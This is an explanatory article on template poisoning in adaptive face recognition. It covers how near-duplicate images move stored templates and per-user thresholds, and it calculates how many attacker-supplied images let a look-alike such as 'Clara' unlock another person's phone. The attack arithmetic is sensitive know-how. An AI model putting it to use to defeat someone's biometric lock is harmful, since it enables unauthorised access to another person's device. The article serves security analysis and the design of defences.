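# Repeated near-duplicate enrolment in adaptive face recognition: whether it widens acceptance, and how to limit it

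## How an adaptive face recognition system stores, compares and updates a face

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to confirm or find out who someone is. People use it to unlock phones and pass through border gates, and investigators use it to search photo archives. A system can only recognise people whose faces it has on record. Many systems keep that record unchanged after registration, but an adaptive system updates it during use so that recognition keeps working as the face, the camera angle and the light vary. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) call this "biometric reference adaptation" in their vocabulary of biometrics, and define it as automatic, incremental updating of the stored reference.

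When a system adapts, every image added to the record affects which images it will accept later, so someone who presents many slightly varied images of a similar face may cause it to accept the wrong person. In the main published attacks, the stored face data changes and the threshold stays the same, so the usual shorthand that "the threshold widens" is inaccurate for them.

### From camera to decision

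*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of complete face recognition systems, describes how a system processes a single image from a phone's camera. One neural network finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it. The software uses these to crop and straighten the picture, so that every face ends up in roughly the same position. A second network checks for a live person, as opposed to a printed photograph or a replayed video. A third turns the face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in this case). This third network is trained so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart.

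Enrolment is the deliberate registration of a face. The system runs the steps above on one or more images and keeps the resulting embeddings, or their average, as the person's template. At each later attempt, it computes a new embedding and a score for how similar that embedding is to the template. If the similarity score reaches a preset number, the acceptance threshold, the system accepts the person. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy, so the right value depends on that policy.

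Checking a claimed identity in this way is called one-to-one verification. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, contrast it with one-to-many identification, where the system searches a whole collection for the face. Some searches only rank the candidates, on the assumption that the person is in the collection, while others must also be able to return no match. The chance of a wrong match grows with the size of the collection. If a comparison between two strangers produces a wrong match once in 10,000 times, and the comparisons are independent, a search through 10,000 strangers has about a 63% chance of producing at least one. An adaptive system may then add the new image to the wrong person's template.

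### Two kinds of error

A threshold can lead to two kinds of error. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by other people that the system accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of the owner's attempts that it rejects.

Suppose Anna tries to unlock her phone ten times. Eight of her scores are above 0.80, and the other two are 0.74 and 0.66. Ten other people then try once each. Her cousin Clara scores 0.78, someone else scores 0.70, and the rest stay below 0.60. The error rates depend on where the threshold is:

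| Acceptance threshold | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.72 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At 0.72 both rates are 10%, and the value at which they are equal is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it sums up a system in one number. Few owners would run a system at that setting, since letting a stranger in is usually worse than asking Anna to try again.

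Real systems aim for error rates far too low to measure with ten attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. These rates are similar to FAR and FRR but exclude attempts in which the software failed to extract a usable face. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* gives a FAR below one in 100,000 for face sign-in on Windows computers.

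A FAR also depends on which other people the system is tested against. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, compared 2,476 frontal studio photographs with one another, using a commercial algorithm that scores similarity from 0 to 1. About 6.1 million of the comparisons were between different people. At a threshold of 0.755, the algorithm wrongly matched 24 of them, all between identical twins. The study's 492 participants included two pairs of twins, and without them the measured rate would have been zero. Raising the threshold to 0.92 removed none of the 24 errors.

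### Why the stored face has to change

Kim and colleagues list lighting, head pose, expression, ageing, glasses, masks and poor image quality as things that make images of one person differ. A template from a single session covers few of these. Orrù (2021), in *Template update algorithms and their application to face recognition systems*, objects that re-enrolling people from time to time to cover more of them is invasive, expensive and slow, and that a human supervisor can hardly tell which images would represent the person best. Adaptive systems therefore use template updates, which change the template during use with images captured after enrolment.

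Over a few years, ageing may be one of the weaker reasons to update a stored template, though it is the one people cite most readily. Schulz and colleagues photographed people repeatedly for more than two and a half years. With their main commercial algorithm, the average score against the first photograph fell by about 0.009 in the first year and by about 0.016 in the third, which is trivial when the owner's scores average 0.99 and the threshold is 0.755. Camera angle mattered far more. When the camera was 45 degrees below the face, the system refused 17% of the images, mostly because the software could not extract a template from them. The study used studio pictures of neutral faces without glasses, so we can infer little from it about beards, dark rooms or a gap of ten years. Scores also fell faster with the open-source algorithms than with the commercial ones. Still, for a good algorithm,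 the case for frequent updating rests more on differences between captures than on ageing.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) divides template updates into unsupervised and supervised. In an unsupervised update, the system adds an image solely because it matched the template. The user does nothing extra and usually notices nothing. In a supervised update, the system first requires another proof of identity, typically a PIN or password. Apple's Face ID uses both kinds, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. On Windows, the user starts the update, so it is closer to a second enrolment than to an automatic update. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* advises people whose face the computer fails to recognise to sign in with a PIN or password and then choose "Improve recognition", which adds another scan to the template.

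An unsupervised update can only use images that the system already accepts, so if the new beard caused a refusal, the system never adds the picture it most needs. A PIN-confirmed update can add that picture, but the PIN proves only that someone who knows it is there and does not verify whose face is in front of the camera.

### What an update does to the template

Besides the acceptance threshold, an adaptive system needs an update threshold, which is the similarity a new image must reach before the system adds it to the template. Researchers have tended to make the update threshold stricter. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* describes it as very conservative, to keep impostors out. A strict update threshold can also prevent the template from adapting. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) set the acceptance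 threshold for each of 40 people at a FAR of 1% and the update threshold at a FAR of zero. Most of the 40 templates then never changed in normal use. Lovisotto and colleagues report that current products generally use the same threshold for both purposes, to keep up with changes in the face. Any image similar enough to unlock such a device is therefore also similar enough to alter its template.

The effect of adding an embedding depends on how the system compares faces. A system using the centroid rule compares a new image with the average of the stored embeddings, while one using the nearest-sample rule compares it with the closest stored embedding. Lovisotto and colleagues tested both rules on three neural networks, with ten images per person, and the centroid rule had the lower EER on all three (0.9% against 1.3% on the best network).

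The acceptance region is the set of all embeddings that the system would accept as a given person. Biggio and colleagues compute similarity as 1/(1 + distance), so at a threshold of 0.80 a new embedding must lie within 0.25 of the average. The acceptance region is then a ball of radius 0.25 centred on the average. Under the nearest-sample rule, the region is the union of such balls, one around each stored embedding.

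With the centroid rule, an update moves the centre. If c is the old average, x the new embedding and n the number of samples, the new average is

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

so the centre travels one nth of the way towards the new image. The update policy determines what happens to n. A growing window keeps every past sample. Starting from ten enrolled images, the first addition moves the average by an eleventh of the distance and the ninetieth by only a hundredth, so the template becomes harder and harder to shift. A fixed window discards old data as new data arrives and holds n constant. With n at ten, every addition moves the average by a tenth, however long the system has been running, and the original enrolment gradually fades out. The fixed window follows a changing face better, for the same reason that it follows a wrong one better. It also saves memory where the system stores individual embeddings,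 and Orrù gives the unchecked growth of stored data as one of the main obstacles to using adaptive systems on small devices.

Drift is the gradual movement of a template or its acceptance region through successive updates. Adaptive systems are designed to produce some drift.

### Near-duplicates, contamination and poisoning

A near-duplicate is an image whose embedding differs only slightly from one already stored. Two frames of the owner taken a second apart will usually qualify, and a picture from the following morning may too. An image of a look-alike, another person whose embedding lies unusually close to the owner's, may also qualify. Kim and colleagues mention identical twins, relatives and unrelated people who resemble each other. The similarity score alone does not show whether an image is of the owner or a look-alike. In the photographs that Schulz and colleagues took, two images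 of the same twin scored 0.994 on average, and images of one twin against the other scored 0.964. A careful analyst with studio pictures could separate those values, but a phone with its threshold at 0.755 would accept both.

A template is contaminated when it holds data from someone other than its owner, such as a look-alike's image. Contamination can be accidental. When someone does it deliberately to change the system's later decisions, it is called poisoning.

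In machine learning, "poisoning" also has an older and broader meaning, which is tampering with the data developers use to train a neural network. Le Roux and colleagues study a scenario in which an attacker alters some of the training images so that the network learns a hidden response to a pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses. Anyone who wears the pattern can later exploit that response. This attack requires access to the supply chain, and every product that uses the network has the flaw. Template poisoning changes the stored data of one enrolled person and leaves the network unaltered. The attacker works through the ordinary camera after the product has shipped. Deleting that person's template and enrolling them again removes the contamination, but re-enrolling every user would not remove a hidden response from a network.

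### Three meanings of "a wider threshold"

Anna's phone has an acceptance threshold of 0.80. Her cousin Clara scores 0.78, so she cannot unlock it. A month later, she can. People would say that the threshold has widened, which could mean any of three things.

The stored threshold may have gone down. If someone lowers it to 0.75, Clara is accepted with the same score as before. Thresholds do change in real systems, though not always downward. According to Microsoft, Windows Hello raises its threshold when several users enrol on one computer, because each extra user adds another chance of a wrong match. The traditional algorithm that Orrù describes recalculates its update threshold from the stored samples after every batch of additions, so a contaminated template could affect that threshold.

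The acceptance region can also change while the threshold stays at 0.80. Anna's template has taken in images that lie closer to Clara's face, so Clara now scores 0.82 against it and is accepted. Under the centroid rule, the region has moved and may now exclude some of Anna's own images. Under the nearest-sample rule with a growing window, the region has expanded and still includes every image it included before.

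Finally, people may mean that a measurement, the FAR, has risen from 0 of 10 to 1 of 10. Either of the changes above could cause that, but so could replacing one of the ten strangers in the test with Anna's twin, with no change in the phone. Conversely, a region that has moved towards Clara alone may leave the FAR for ordinary strangers almost unchanged. Lovisotto and colleagues found that error rates hardly changed after their attacks.

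Whether repeated near-duplicates "widen acceptance" depends on whether the phrase refers to the stored threshold, the acceptance region or the FAR. Each needs a different check. An engineer can read the threshold from the configuration. A change in the acceptance region shows up only in the template or in how particular people score against it, and measuring the FAR requires a test with a known set of people. Rules written for one of these can miss the others. For example, NIST requires a fixed threshold to prevent different settings for different demographic groups, but it also allows systems to update templates with samples from everyday use if the adaptation has a time limit. A product can therefore meet the threshold requirement while its acceptance region drifts.

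## Finding out what moves: the threshold, the template or the acceptance region

Clara can now unlock Anna's phone, although the threshold still reads 0.80. To find out what moved, we need to know how the phone compares a new image with the stored ones, and whether its threshold is fixed or calculated from the stored faces. The effect of near-duplicates depends on these rules, and under some of them near-duplicates make the system stricter.

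The threshold is usually constant. Holikov, Donets and colleagues write in *Analysis of the Influence of Cosine Distance Threshold Values* that practical systems usually have one universal threshold, chosen to give the EER or a particular FAR. Lovisotto and colleagues also fixed their threshold in advance, using 100 people who took no part in the attacks, so any change in acceptance during their experiments came from the stored samples.

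### Nearest-sample rule: the region grows

Distances are easier to work with here than similarities, so we define the threshold as the radius of the ball around each stored embedding. Lovisotto and colleagues used a radius of 0.901 with the FaceNet network. We round this to 0.90.

Suppose Anna's template holds one embedding and Clara's embedding is 1.25 away from it, so the phone refuses her. Someone then presents an image whose embedding is 0.90 from Anna's, in Clara's direction. The phone accepts the image and stores it. Clara is only 0.35 from this new sample, well within the radius, so after one added image the phone accepts her undisguised face.

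Near-duplicates take longer to let Clara in than the single large jump. If each new image lies 0.05 further along the same line, the seventh is 0.35 from Anna's original embedding and 0.90 from Clara, so Clara is accepted only once the seventh is added. These small steps are much harder to tell from normal use than the jump, since each is only 0.05 from something already in the template. An update threshold that admitted only images within 0.10 of a stored sample would block the jump but let all seven small steps through.

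Both counts assume that someone can place embeddings anywhere along a straight line, which no one can do with a camera. The route from Anna to Clara is also curved, because FaceNet's embeddings all have length 1 and so lie on the surface of a sphere. Along that curve, the jump still takes one image, but the small steps take nine.

Anna has no reason to notice any of this, since the system still accepts every picture of her that it accepted before. This stops being true with a fixed window, which eventually discards her original sample and the ball around it.

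The effect of near-duplicates depends more on whether they drift in a consistent direction than on how many there are. A hundred pictures of Anna at the same desk give a hundred balls that almost coincide, so together they cover hardly more than a single ball does.

### How much several references add

Each stored reference embedding gives a stranger another chance to match. If a random stranger matches each reference with probability p, the chance of matching at least one of k references is at most kp. It equals kp only if no stranger would match more than one. If the matches are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is almost the same as kp when p is tiny.

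The figures in Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* agree with this bound:

| | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|
| Face ID | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 500,000 with two appearances |
| Touch ID | less than 1 in 50,000 | up to 1 in 10,000 with five fingerprints |

Enrolling two appearances in Face ID doubles the false-match rate, and enrolling five fingerprints in Touch ID multiplies its rate by five. In both cases the owner adds the extra references deliberately. Apple gives no corresponding figure for images that Face ID adds by itself.

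Five fingers have five different patterns, so a stranger who matches one is hardly more likely than anyone else to match another, and the total false match rate comes close to kp for k references that each have a rate of p. Near-duplicates add much less because they overlap. If nine out of ten strangers who match one picture also match the other, the pair has a false match rate of 1.1p, compared with 2p for two unrelated references. At Apple's rate of one in a million, a hundred unrelated references could raise the total to one in 10,000, the most that NIST allows, while a hundred near-duplicates would stay far below that.

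These are rates for random strangers. Clara's own chance of getting in went from almost nothing to near certainty.

The number of references also helps to explain why Lovisotto and colleagues needed a smaller radius for the nearest-sample rule (0.901) than for the centroid rule (0.959). The smallest of ten distances tends to be shorter than the distance to the average, for strangers as well as for the owner, so a large radius would let too many strangers in. Because they tuned the radius with ten images per person, it becomes somewhat too large if the window grows to fifty images and the radius stays the same.

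### Centroid rule: the region moves

Suppose Anna's phone instead compares new images with the average of ten enrolled ones. The radius is again 0.90, and Clara is 1.25 from the average. The image that let her in before is 0.90 from the average in her direction. Adding it as the eleventh sample moves the average by an eleventh of that distance, about 0.08. Clara is now 1.17 away, so the phone still refuses her. A near-duplicate 0.05 from the average would have moved it by less than 0.005.

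The ball stays the same size, so as it moves toward Clara it stops covering some of the space on the other side. A picture of Anna on that side was 0.85 from the old average but is 0.93 from the new one, so the phone now rejects it. This rejection warns the owner, though only faintly after one update. Under the nearest-sample rule with a growing window, the owner never gets this warning.

With a growing window, harmless near-duplicates can protect the template, because each one reduces the weight of later images. A system that favours recent images loses some of this protection. Lovisotto and colleagues tried a weighting in which the newest sample counts nearly 150 times as much as the oldest. With eleven samples spread evenly over that scale, the newest has 18% of the total weight, compared with 9% under equal weighting.

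### Average score: near-duplicates can widen the region

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a paper on searches in which the person may not be on record, gives the highest similarity and the average similarity as the two usual ways to get one score from several enrolled images. Taking the highest is the same as the nearest-sample rule. Taking the average resembles the centroid rule, but the two differ, and near-duplicates make the difference apparent.

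Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose Anna's template holds one picture taken in daylight and one taken in a dark bar, and their embeddings are 60 degrees apart. A new image has the highest possible average similarity to the two, 0.87, when its embedding is halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. With a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts any image whose embedding is within 46 degrees of that halfway point.

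Then a fixed window discards the bar picture and takes in a near-duplicate of the daylight one. A new image can now resemble both stored pictures and score close to 1. The threshold is still 0.60, but the system accepts anything within 53 degrees of the daylight picture, so the shorthand is right here that acceptance has widened. But it no longer accepts Anna in a dark bar, because that image is 60 degrees from the daylight picture.

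A varied template makes acceptance harder for everyone, and near-duplicates remove that difficulty once they make up most of the template. This follows from the arithmetic, but Lovisotto and colleagues did not test the rule, and how much it matters in practice depends on how varied real templates are. Something similar happens in voice recognition. In *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System With Speaker Dependent A Priori Decision Thresholds*, Mirghafori and Heck observed that after a system adapts to a speaker, scores rise for impostors as well as for the true speaker, so both reach a fixed threshold more easily. Partly to counter this, they proposed thresholds that the system calculates for each speaker while it runs.

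### One-class support vector machine: the boundary is redrawn

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary from one person's samples alone. Their boundary is flat, and the system accepts any embedding on one side of it as Anna. Because the embeddings lie on a sphere, the acceptance region is the cap that this boundary cuts off.

The software refits the boundary each time it adds a sample to the template. In the strict form of the method, the fit depends only on the outermost samples, so a near-duplicate of a typical picture doesn't move the boundary, but a single unusual picture can tilt it. The preset threshold (0.121 on FaceNet) stays the same, but the formula for the score it applies to can change with each fit.

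The cap can also get bigger. The researchers saw a small rise in FAR with this rule, and suggest that a flat boundary cannot include both the owner's and the attacker's samples without also including more of the space around them.

### Thresholds set by other people's faces

*Facial Recognition Similarity Threshold Adjustment* (Nechyba, 2013), a Google patent, proposes a higher threshold for people with less distinctive faces, because they attract more false matches at any given threshold. At enrolment, the phone compares the new face with a stored collection of other people's faces, which may cover more than 100,000 people. It raises the threshold from its default if the average similarity is high and lowers it if the average is low. In one variant, the phone raises or lowers the threshold according to the highest similarity to any one person in the collection.

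Arandelović (2014), in *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms*, also gives each person a separate threshold. His method fits a statistical curve to the distances between one person's enrolled face and everyone else's, then sets the threshold at the distance within which only a chosen share of strangers would fall. He pictures a change of threshold as a change in the diameter of a sphere around the person's average, so a wider threshold means a larger sphere. But the diameter comes from other people's faces at enrolment, so pictures of Anna that the system adds later would not change it.

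Chou, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-specific Adaptive Threshold for Face Recognition and Authentication*, go further and recalculate thresholds every time the system registers an image. Each stored image has its own threshold, equal to its highest similarity to any stored image of someone else:

σᵢ = max (Fᵢ · Fⱼ), over every stored image j that belongs to a different person from i

F is an embedding of length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. To recognise a new face, the system finds the most similar stored image and accepts the match if the similarity reaches that image's own threshold.

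The test started with an empty database. The researchers presented the images of a collection one by one in random order, checked each decision and then stored the image under its correct name. They repeated this ten times for each of three collections. The fixed thresholds in the comparison came from pairs of images from the same collection.

| Collection | Adaptive thresholds | Fixed threshold | Images of someone not yet enrolled |
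|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | 76.46% | 53.97% (at 0.3779) | 43% |
| Adience | 84.30% | 80.60% (at 0.2487) | 12% |
| Color FERET | 83.79% | 80.72% (at 0.3968) | 9% |

The percentages in the two middle columns are shares of correct decisions, and the last column is calculated from the numbers of people and images in each collection. The large gain is on LFW, where newcomers are most common. A threshold tuned on pairs is too loose for a search through thousands of stored images, because an image of someone else will often score above it. Much of the gain may therefore come from stricter acceptance, which a higher fixed threshold would also have provided. The accuracy figure combines correct acceptances with correct refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from strictness.

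A threshold set in this way cannot loosen unless someone deletes or renames something. It is the maximum of a set of similarities, and a new image of another person adds to that set, so the maximum can only rise or stay the same. More pictures of Anna add nothing to the set for her existing images, so near-duplicates in her template cannot loosen these thresholds.

Near-duplicates can tighten thresholds when they are enrolled under another name. Suppose one of Anna's stored images has a threshold of 0.35, and a look-alike whose picture has a similarity of 0.70 to it enrols as someone else. The threshold rises to 0.70. If Anna usually scores between 0.60 and 0.80 against that image, the system now refuses many of her attempts, and it may lock her out if her other images are affected too. The effect would be worse if Anna herself were enrolled under two names, say after a change of surname,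 because two very similar pictures might raise each other's thresholds to 0.95. Chou and colleagues always stored images under the right name, so their accuracy figures include no such cases.

Stricter thresholds do not guarantee a smaller acceptance region either. If the system stores a picture halfway between Anna and Clara under Anna's name, that picture gets its own threshold and region. If Clara is enrolled, the threshold is at least the picture's similarity to her stored image, which offers some protection. If Clara has never enrolled, her face does not affect the threshold, and Anna's region can grow towards her while every existing threshold stays the same or rises.

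The patent *Processing circuit and processing method applied to face recognition system* describes a single threshold for the whole system, so near-duplicates of one person can affect matching for everyone. At each registration, the software finds the distance from every stored embedding to its nearest neighbour. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and uses one near the start of the list, for example at the 1% position, as the new maximum distance for a match. This maximum can never exceed its initial value. But the calculation includes distances between images of the same person. If a database of 100 embeddings holds two pictures of Anna that are 0.05 apart, the 1% position gives 0.05 as the limit for everybody. Moving to the 2% position would not help, because each picture is the other's nearest neighbour, so 0.05 appears twice. The patent allows further calculation on the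 chosen distance, and a real product would need some.

A system may also adapt more than its thresholds to each person. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) combines several recognition models and uses the stored images to estimate how much weight each model should have for each person. In one of its tests, the system stores any image whose score exceeds an enrolment threshold. If such a system then re-estimates the weights, an accepted image changes both the set of stored images and how the system calculates scores.

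### Thresholds fitted to the owner's own scores

A threshold behaves differently when it depends on images that the system has already accepted as the owner's. For example, it might be the average score of those images minus three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose four images of Anna have scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80. For simplicity, this example assumes that stored scores don't change when new ones arrive.

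| Scores in the calculation | Average | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's four | 0.800 | 0.014 | 0.758 |
| plus four of 0.76 | 0.780 | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| plus two of 0.99 | 0.863 | 0.090 | 0.592 |
| plus four of 0.99 | 0.895 | 0.096 | 0.608 |
| plus 23 of 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.068 | 0.759 |

In a system like this, images that only just pass, at 0.76, lower the threshold to 0.713. Images at 0.72 can then pass and lower it further. A look-alike who scores 0.72 also gets in because the threshold has fallen, even if her score against the template has not changed.

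Near-duplicates that match the template almost perfectly, with scores of 0.99, can loosen the system at first and later tighten it. They raise the average score, but they increase the spread much more, and the rule subtracts three times the spread from the average. Two of them are enough to bring the threshold down to its lowest value, 0.592. The threshold then climbs because the near-duplicates become the majority and the spread shrinks. It returns to its starting value when they make up about 85% of the scores. If they keep coming, it approaches 0.99 and the system rejects most ordinary pictures of Anna.

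*Adaptive Threshold for Online Object Recognition and Re-identification Tasks* (Bohara, 2020) describes a face recognition method with a related weakness. The method uses one threshold for the whole database and refits it when someone adds or deletes a face. The software collects the similarities between images of the same person and between images of different people, fits a bell curve to each group, and takes the point where the curves cross as the first candidate for the threshold. Suppose the different-person similarities average 0.10 and the same-person ones 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. The curves cross at 0.35. If near-duplicates then make up a fifth of the same-person pairs, with similarities close to 1, the same-person curve widens and the crossing point falls to about 0.32 for every person in the database. The program then checks the candidate against the stored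 images and searches for a better value if the results are poor, so the final threshold may not follow the crossing point.

Bohara reports 88.3% accuracy with the adaptive threshold and 78.2% with the best of three fixed thresholds. The software fitted and tested the adaptive threshold on the same collections, and nobody tried to manipulate it.

Pisani's *A study on user-specific threshold configuration for keystroke dynamics* (2024) comes closer to testing contamination, though with typing rhythm instead of faces. His system recalculates each user's threshold after every update. It scores all the stored samples against the current template, discards scores more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and uses the lowest remaining score as the threshold. This rule is sturdier than the one in the illustration because the threshold is always a stored sample's score. With Anna's four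 scores, the threshold is 0.78, and adding a few near-duplicates at 0.99 doesn't change it. But if near-duplicates reach nine tenths of the samples, the rule discards all four of Anna's original scores as outliers and the threshold rises to 0.99.

Pisani fed the system a stream of samples for each of 150 users in two datasets, with an average of 30% of each stream coming from other people. With a fixed window, recalculating the threshold lowered the share of impostor samples that the system accepted from 14.0% to 11.0% in one dataset and from 54.7% to 41.5% in the other. With a growing window, the share rose from 31.2% to 33.6% in the first dataset and fell from 73.3% to 71.5% in the second. Some users' thresholds rose over time and others fell, so the contamination did not generally lower the thresholds. But Pisani chose the impostor samples at random, whereas an attacker would choose them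 for their effect.

There seems to be no published experiment on deliberately poisoning a threshold of this kind in a face recognition system. The danger is still inferred from arithmetic, although designs that adjust thresholds during use have been described. *Adaptive Re-estimation of Speaker Verification Threshold* describes a voice system that adjusts a speaker's threshold after each successful authentication, so whoever is accepted influences the next decision. The patent application *Biometric authentication system* (2008), which covers faces as well as fingerprints and voices, proposes retuning thresholds from logs of everyday use. It mentions that the system may need security procedures to stop an attacker who controls the incoming biometric data from shifting the thresholds to his advantage, and that policies can limit the amount of tuning.

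## Calculating how many images a given drift takes

When Anna's phone compared new images with the average of ten enrolled ones, one image at the edge of the acceptance region moved that average by about 0.08. Clara needed it to move by 0.35. The number of images required depends on how many samples the average covers, how far a new image may lie from it, and whether the system discards old samples. This calculation applies only to the centroid rule; under the nearest-sample rule, one image was enough.

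### The most that one image can do

The update rule, c′ = c + (x − c)/n, averages a new embedding x with n − 1 stored ones whose average is c. The update threshold limits the distance between x and c to d, the update radius. One accepted image can therefore move the average toward the target by at most d/n, and only if its embedding lies at the edge of the permitted region, in the direction of the target. An image at the edge but 60 degrees off that direction moves the average half as far toward the target.

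Let D be the distance the average has to travel. In a fixed window n stays the same, so i images cover at most i × d/n, and the journey takes about

i = nD/d

images. In a growing window that starts with n enrolled images, the first addition moves the average by at most d/(n + 1), the second by d/(n + 2), and so on. The sum 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) is never more than the natural logarithm of 1 + i/n, so i images cover at most d × ln(1 + i/n). Setting this equal to D and solving for i gives the minimum:

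i ≥ n(exp(D/d) − 1)

With ten enrolled images, an update radius of 0.5 and a distance of 1, the fixed window takes 20 images and the growing window at least 64. Adding up the individual steps for the growing window gives 68 rather than 64, because the logarithm slightly overstates the sum.

Only the ratio D/d matters, so it is convenient to measure the distance in update radii. With ten enrolled images, the counts are:

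| Distance to travel | Fixed window | Growing window, by the formula | Growing window, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 radius | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 radii | 20 | 64 | 68 |
| 3 radii | 30 | 191 | 201 |

Both formulas are proportional to n, so twice as many enrolled images means roughly twice as many images to shift them.

The growing window adds little protection against look-alikes, despite how safe it looks in the last row. The average has only a short distance to drift before a look-alike is accepted, and the exponential hardly matters over that distance. If Clara is 1.25 from Anna's average and both radii are 0.90, the average must drift 0.35, or 0.39 update radii. That takes four images in a fixed window and five in a growing one.

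The number of images also depends on when the count stops. Biggio and colleagues count until the victim's average coincides with the attacker's, which is the full distance between the two faces. The attacker is accepted earlier, as soon as the victim's average is within the acceptance radius of her own face. If that radius is also 0.5 in the worked example, she needs 10 images instead of 20, or 19 instead of 68. Similarly, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, simulated an attack on one victim and found that the attacker already had a high chance of acceptance after half the images. Once the average is less than one radius from her undisguised picture, full-size steps would require images that lie past her own face.

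### From web traffic to faces

The formulas come from network security. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a program that averages normal requests to a web server and raises an alarm when a new request is too far from the average. The program updates the average with the requests it accepts, so an attacker can send a series of requests that each pass as normal but move the average towards a malicious request, until the malicious request passes too. Geometrically, this is the same problem as with Anna's phone.

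Kloft and Laskov give a new proof of the exponential result for the growing window, which they credit to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. The fixed-window result is their own, and they call it "surprisingly pessimistic". They also prove that putting every sample at the edge of the permitted region, on the line towards the target, is optimal for the attacker. The formula nD/d is exact under the rule they call "average-out", where the window makes room by removing one nth of the old average. If the window removes a stored sample at random, the formula gives the expected progress.

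The formulas Biggio and colleagues printed when they applied these results to faces contain a mistake. Their similarity score is 1/(1 + distance), so an update threshold θ corresponds to a radius of 1/θ − 1. Their derivation includes this conversion, but the two formulas that follow divide the distance by θ instead of by the radius. In the worked example, the update radius is 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.67. Dividing by 0.67 gives 15 and 35 images instead of the correct 20 and 64.

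The error also reverses the calculated effect of the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80 halves the radius to 0.25, which doubles the fixed-window count from 20 to 40. The printed formula instead gives a drop from 15 to 13, which would mean that a stricter update threshold makes the template easier to shift. Anyone who uses the paper to choose a threshold should replace the threshold in the formula with the radius. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because their counts come from simulated attacks.

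### When the owner's images arrive in between

So far, every update has come from the attacker. Suppose instead that she supplies only a share ν of the accepted images, and that the rest are the owner's, scattered around the original average. Once the average has drifted by D radii, each of the attacker's images pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius, and each of the owner's pulls it back by D/n on average. The further it has drifted, the stronger the pull. Push and pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives a drift of

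D = ν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected drift in an average-out window never exceeds this value, however many images the attacker sends. To reach a drift of D radii, she must therefore supply a share D/(1 + D) of all accepted images. That is two thirds for two radii, half for one radius, and 28% for Clara, who needs 0.39 radii. If Clara supplies every second image, her expected entry comes after about ten updates, five of them hers, compared with four if every image is hers.

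*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) tested the prediction with a simulated attack on recorded web traffic. The malicious request lay 0.18 radii outside the boundary, for which the formula requires the attacker to supply 15.2% of the traffic. The attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Across the 20 kinds of malicious request tested, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%.

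That agreement is impressive, but the ceiling is much less reliable for a face template. It applies only to the expected drift, and the actual drift can be higher or lower. The required shares for web traffic are based on 1,000 stored requests. With a share of one quarter, the ceiling is 0.33 radii, and Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.03 with 1,000 samples. With ten samples, it could be as large as 0.32, so the average might by chance move well past the 0.39 that Clara needs.

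Luck may not be necessary, because the theorem also assumes that the images arrive in random order, whereas someone who has Anna's phone for a few minutes can supply four in a row. Those four may be a tiny share of the month's updates, but they are 40% of the last ten, and a window of ten mostly reflects those ten. They move the average by 0.36, which puts Clara just inside the boundary at 0.89. One typical picture of Anna then reverses a tenth of that drift and puts Clara outside again at 0.93, unless Clara has meanwhile unlocked the phone with her own face and so added to the template.

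A further assumption is that the system goes on accepting the owner's images throughout. In practice it starts to refuse some of them as the region moves away, and refused images cannot pull the average back, so the drift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore prove a second bound, for a system that restores a safe state and stops updating once it refuses more than a share α of legitimate samples. The ceiling on the expected drift becomes

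D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α is close to zero, this is the old ceiling. When α is 5%, the false non-match rate that NIST recommends staying under, the ceiling for an attacker who supplies a quarter of the images rises from 0.33 to 0.40 radii. The theorem then no longer rules out Clara's entry, even on average.

### Repetition without a direction

The formulas apply to images that keep advancing, not to repeated copies of one image. An exact copy of the average does not move it, because x − c is zero. Copies of any other accepted image move the average towards that image but not past it. In an average-out window of ten, ten copies close about 65% of the gap, and more copies close most of the rest. If the image started 0.05 from the average, even ten thousand copies cannot move the average more than 0.05.

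Five copies of an image at the edge, 0.90 from Anna's average in Clara's direction, are enough to let Clara in. That is only one more image than a series that advances each time needs. But copies of that image can't move the average more than 0.90 from where it started. Moving it further takes new images that lie further out.

Near-duplicates that vary at random achieve very little. In the worked example each step is 0.05 long, so 20 aligned steps cover a distance of 1. If every step goes in a random direction, most of the movement cancels out and the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

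0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22

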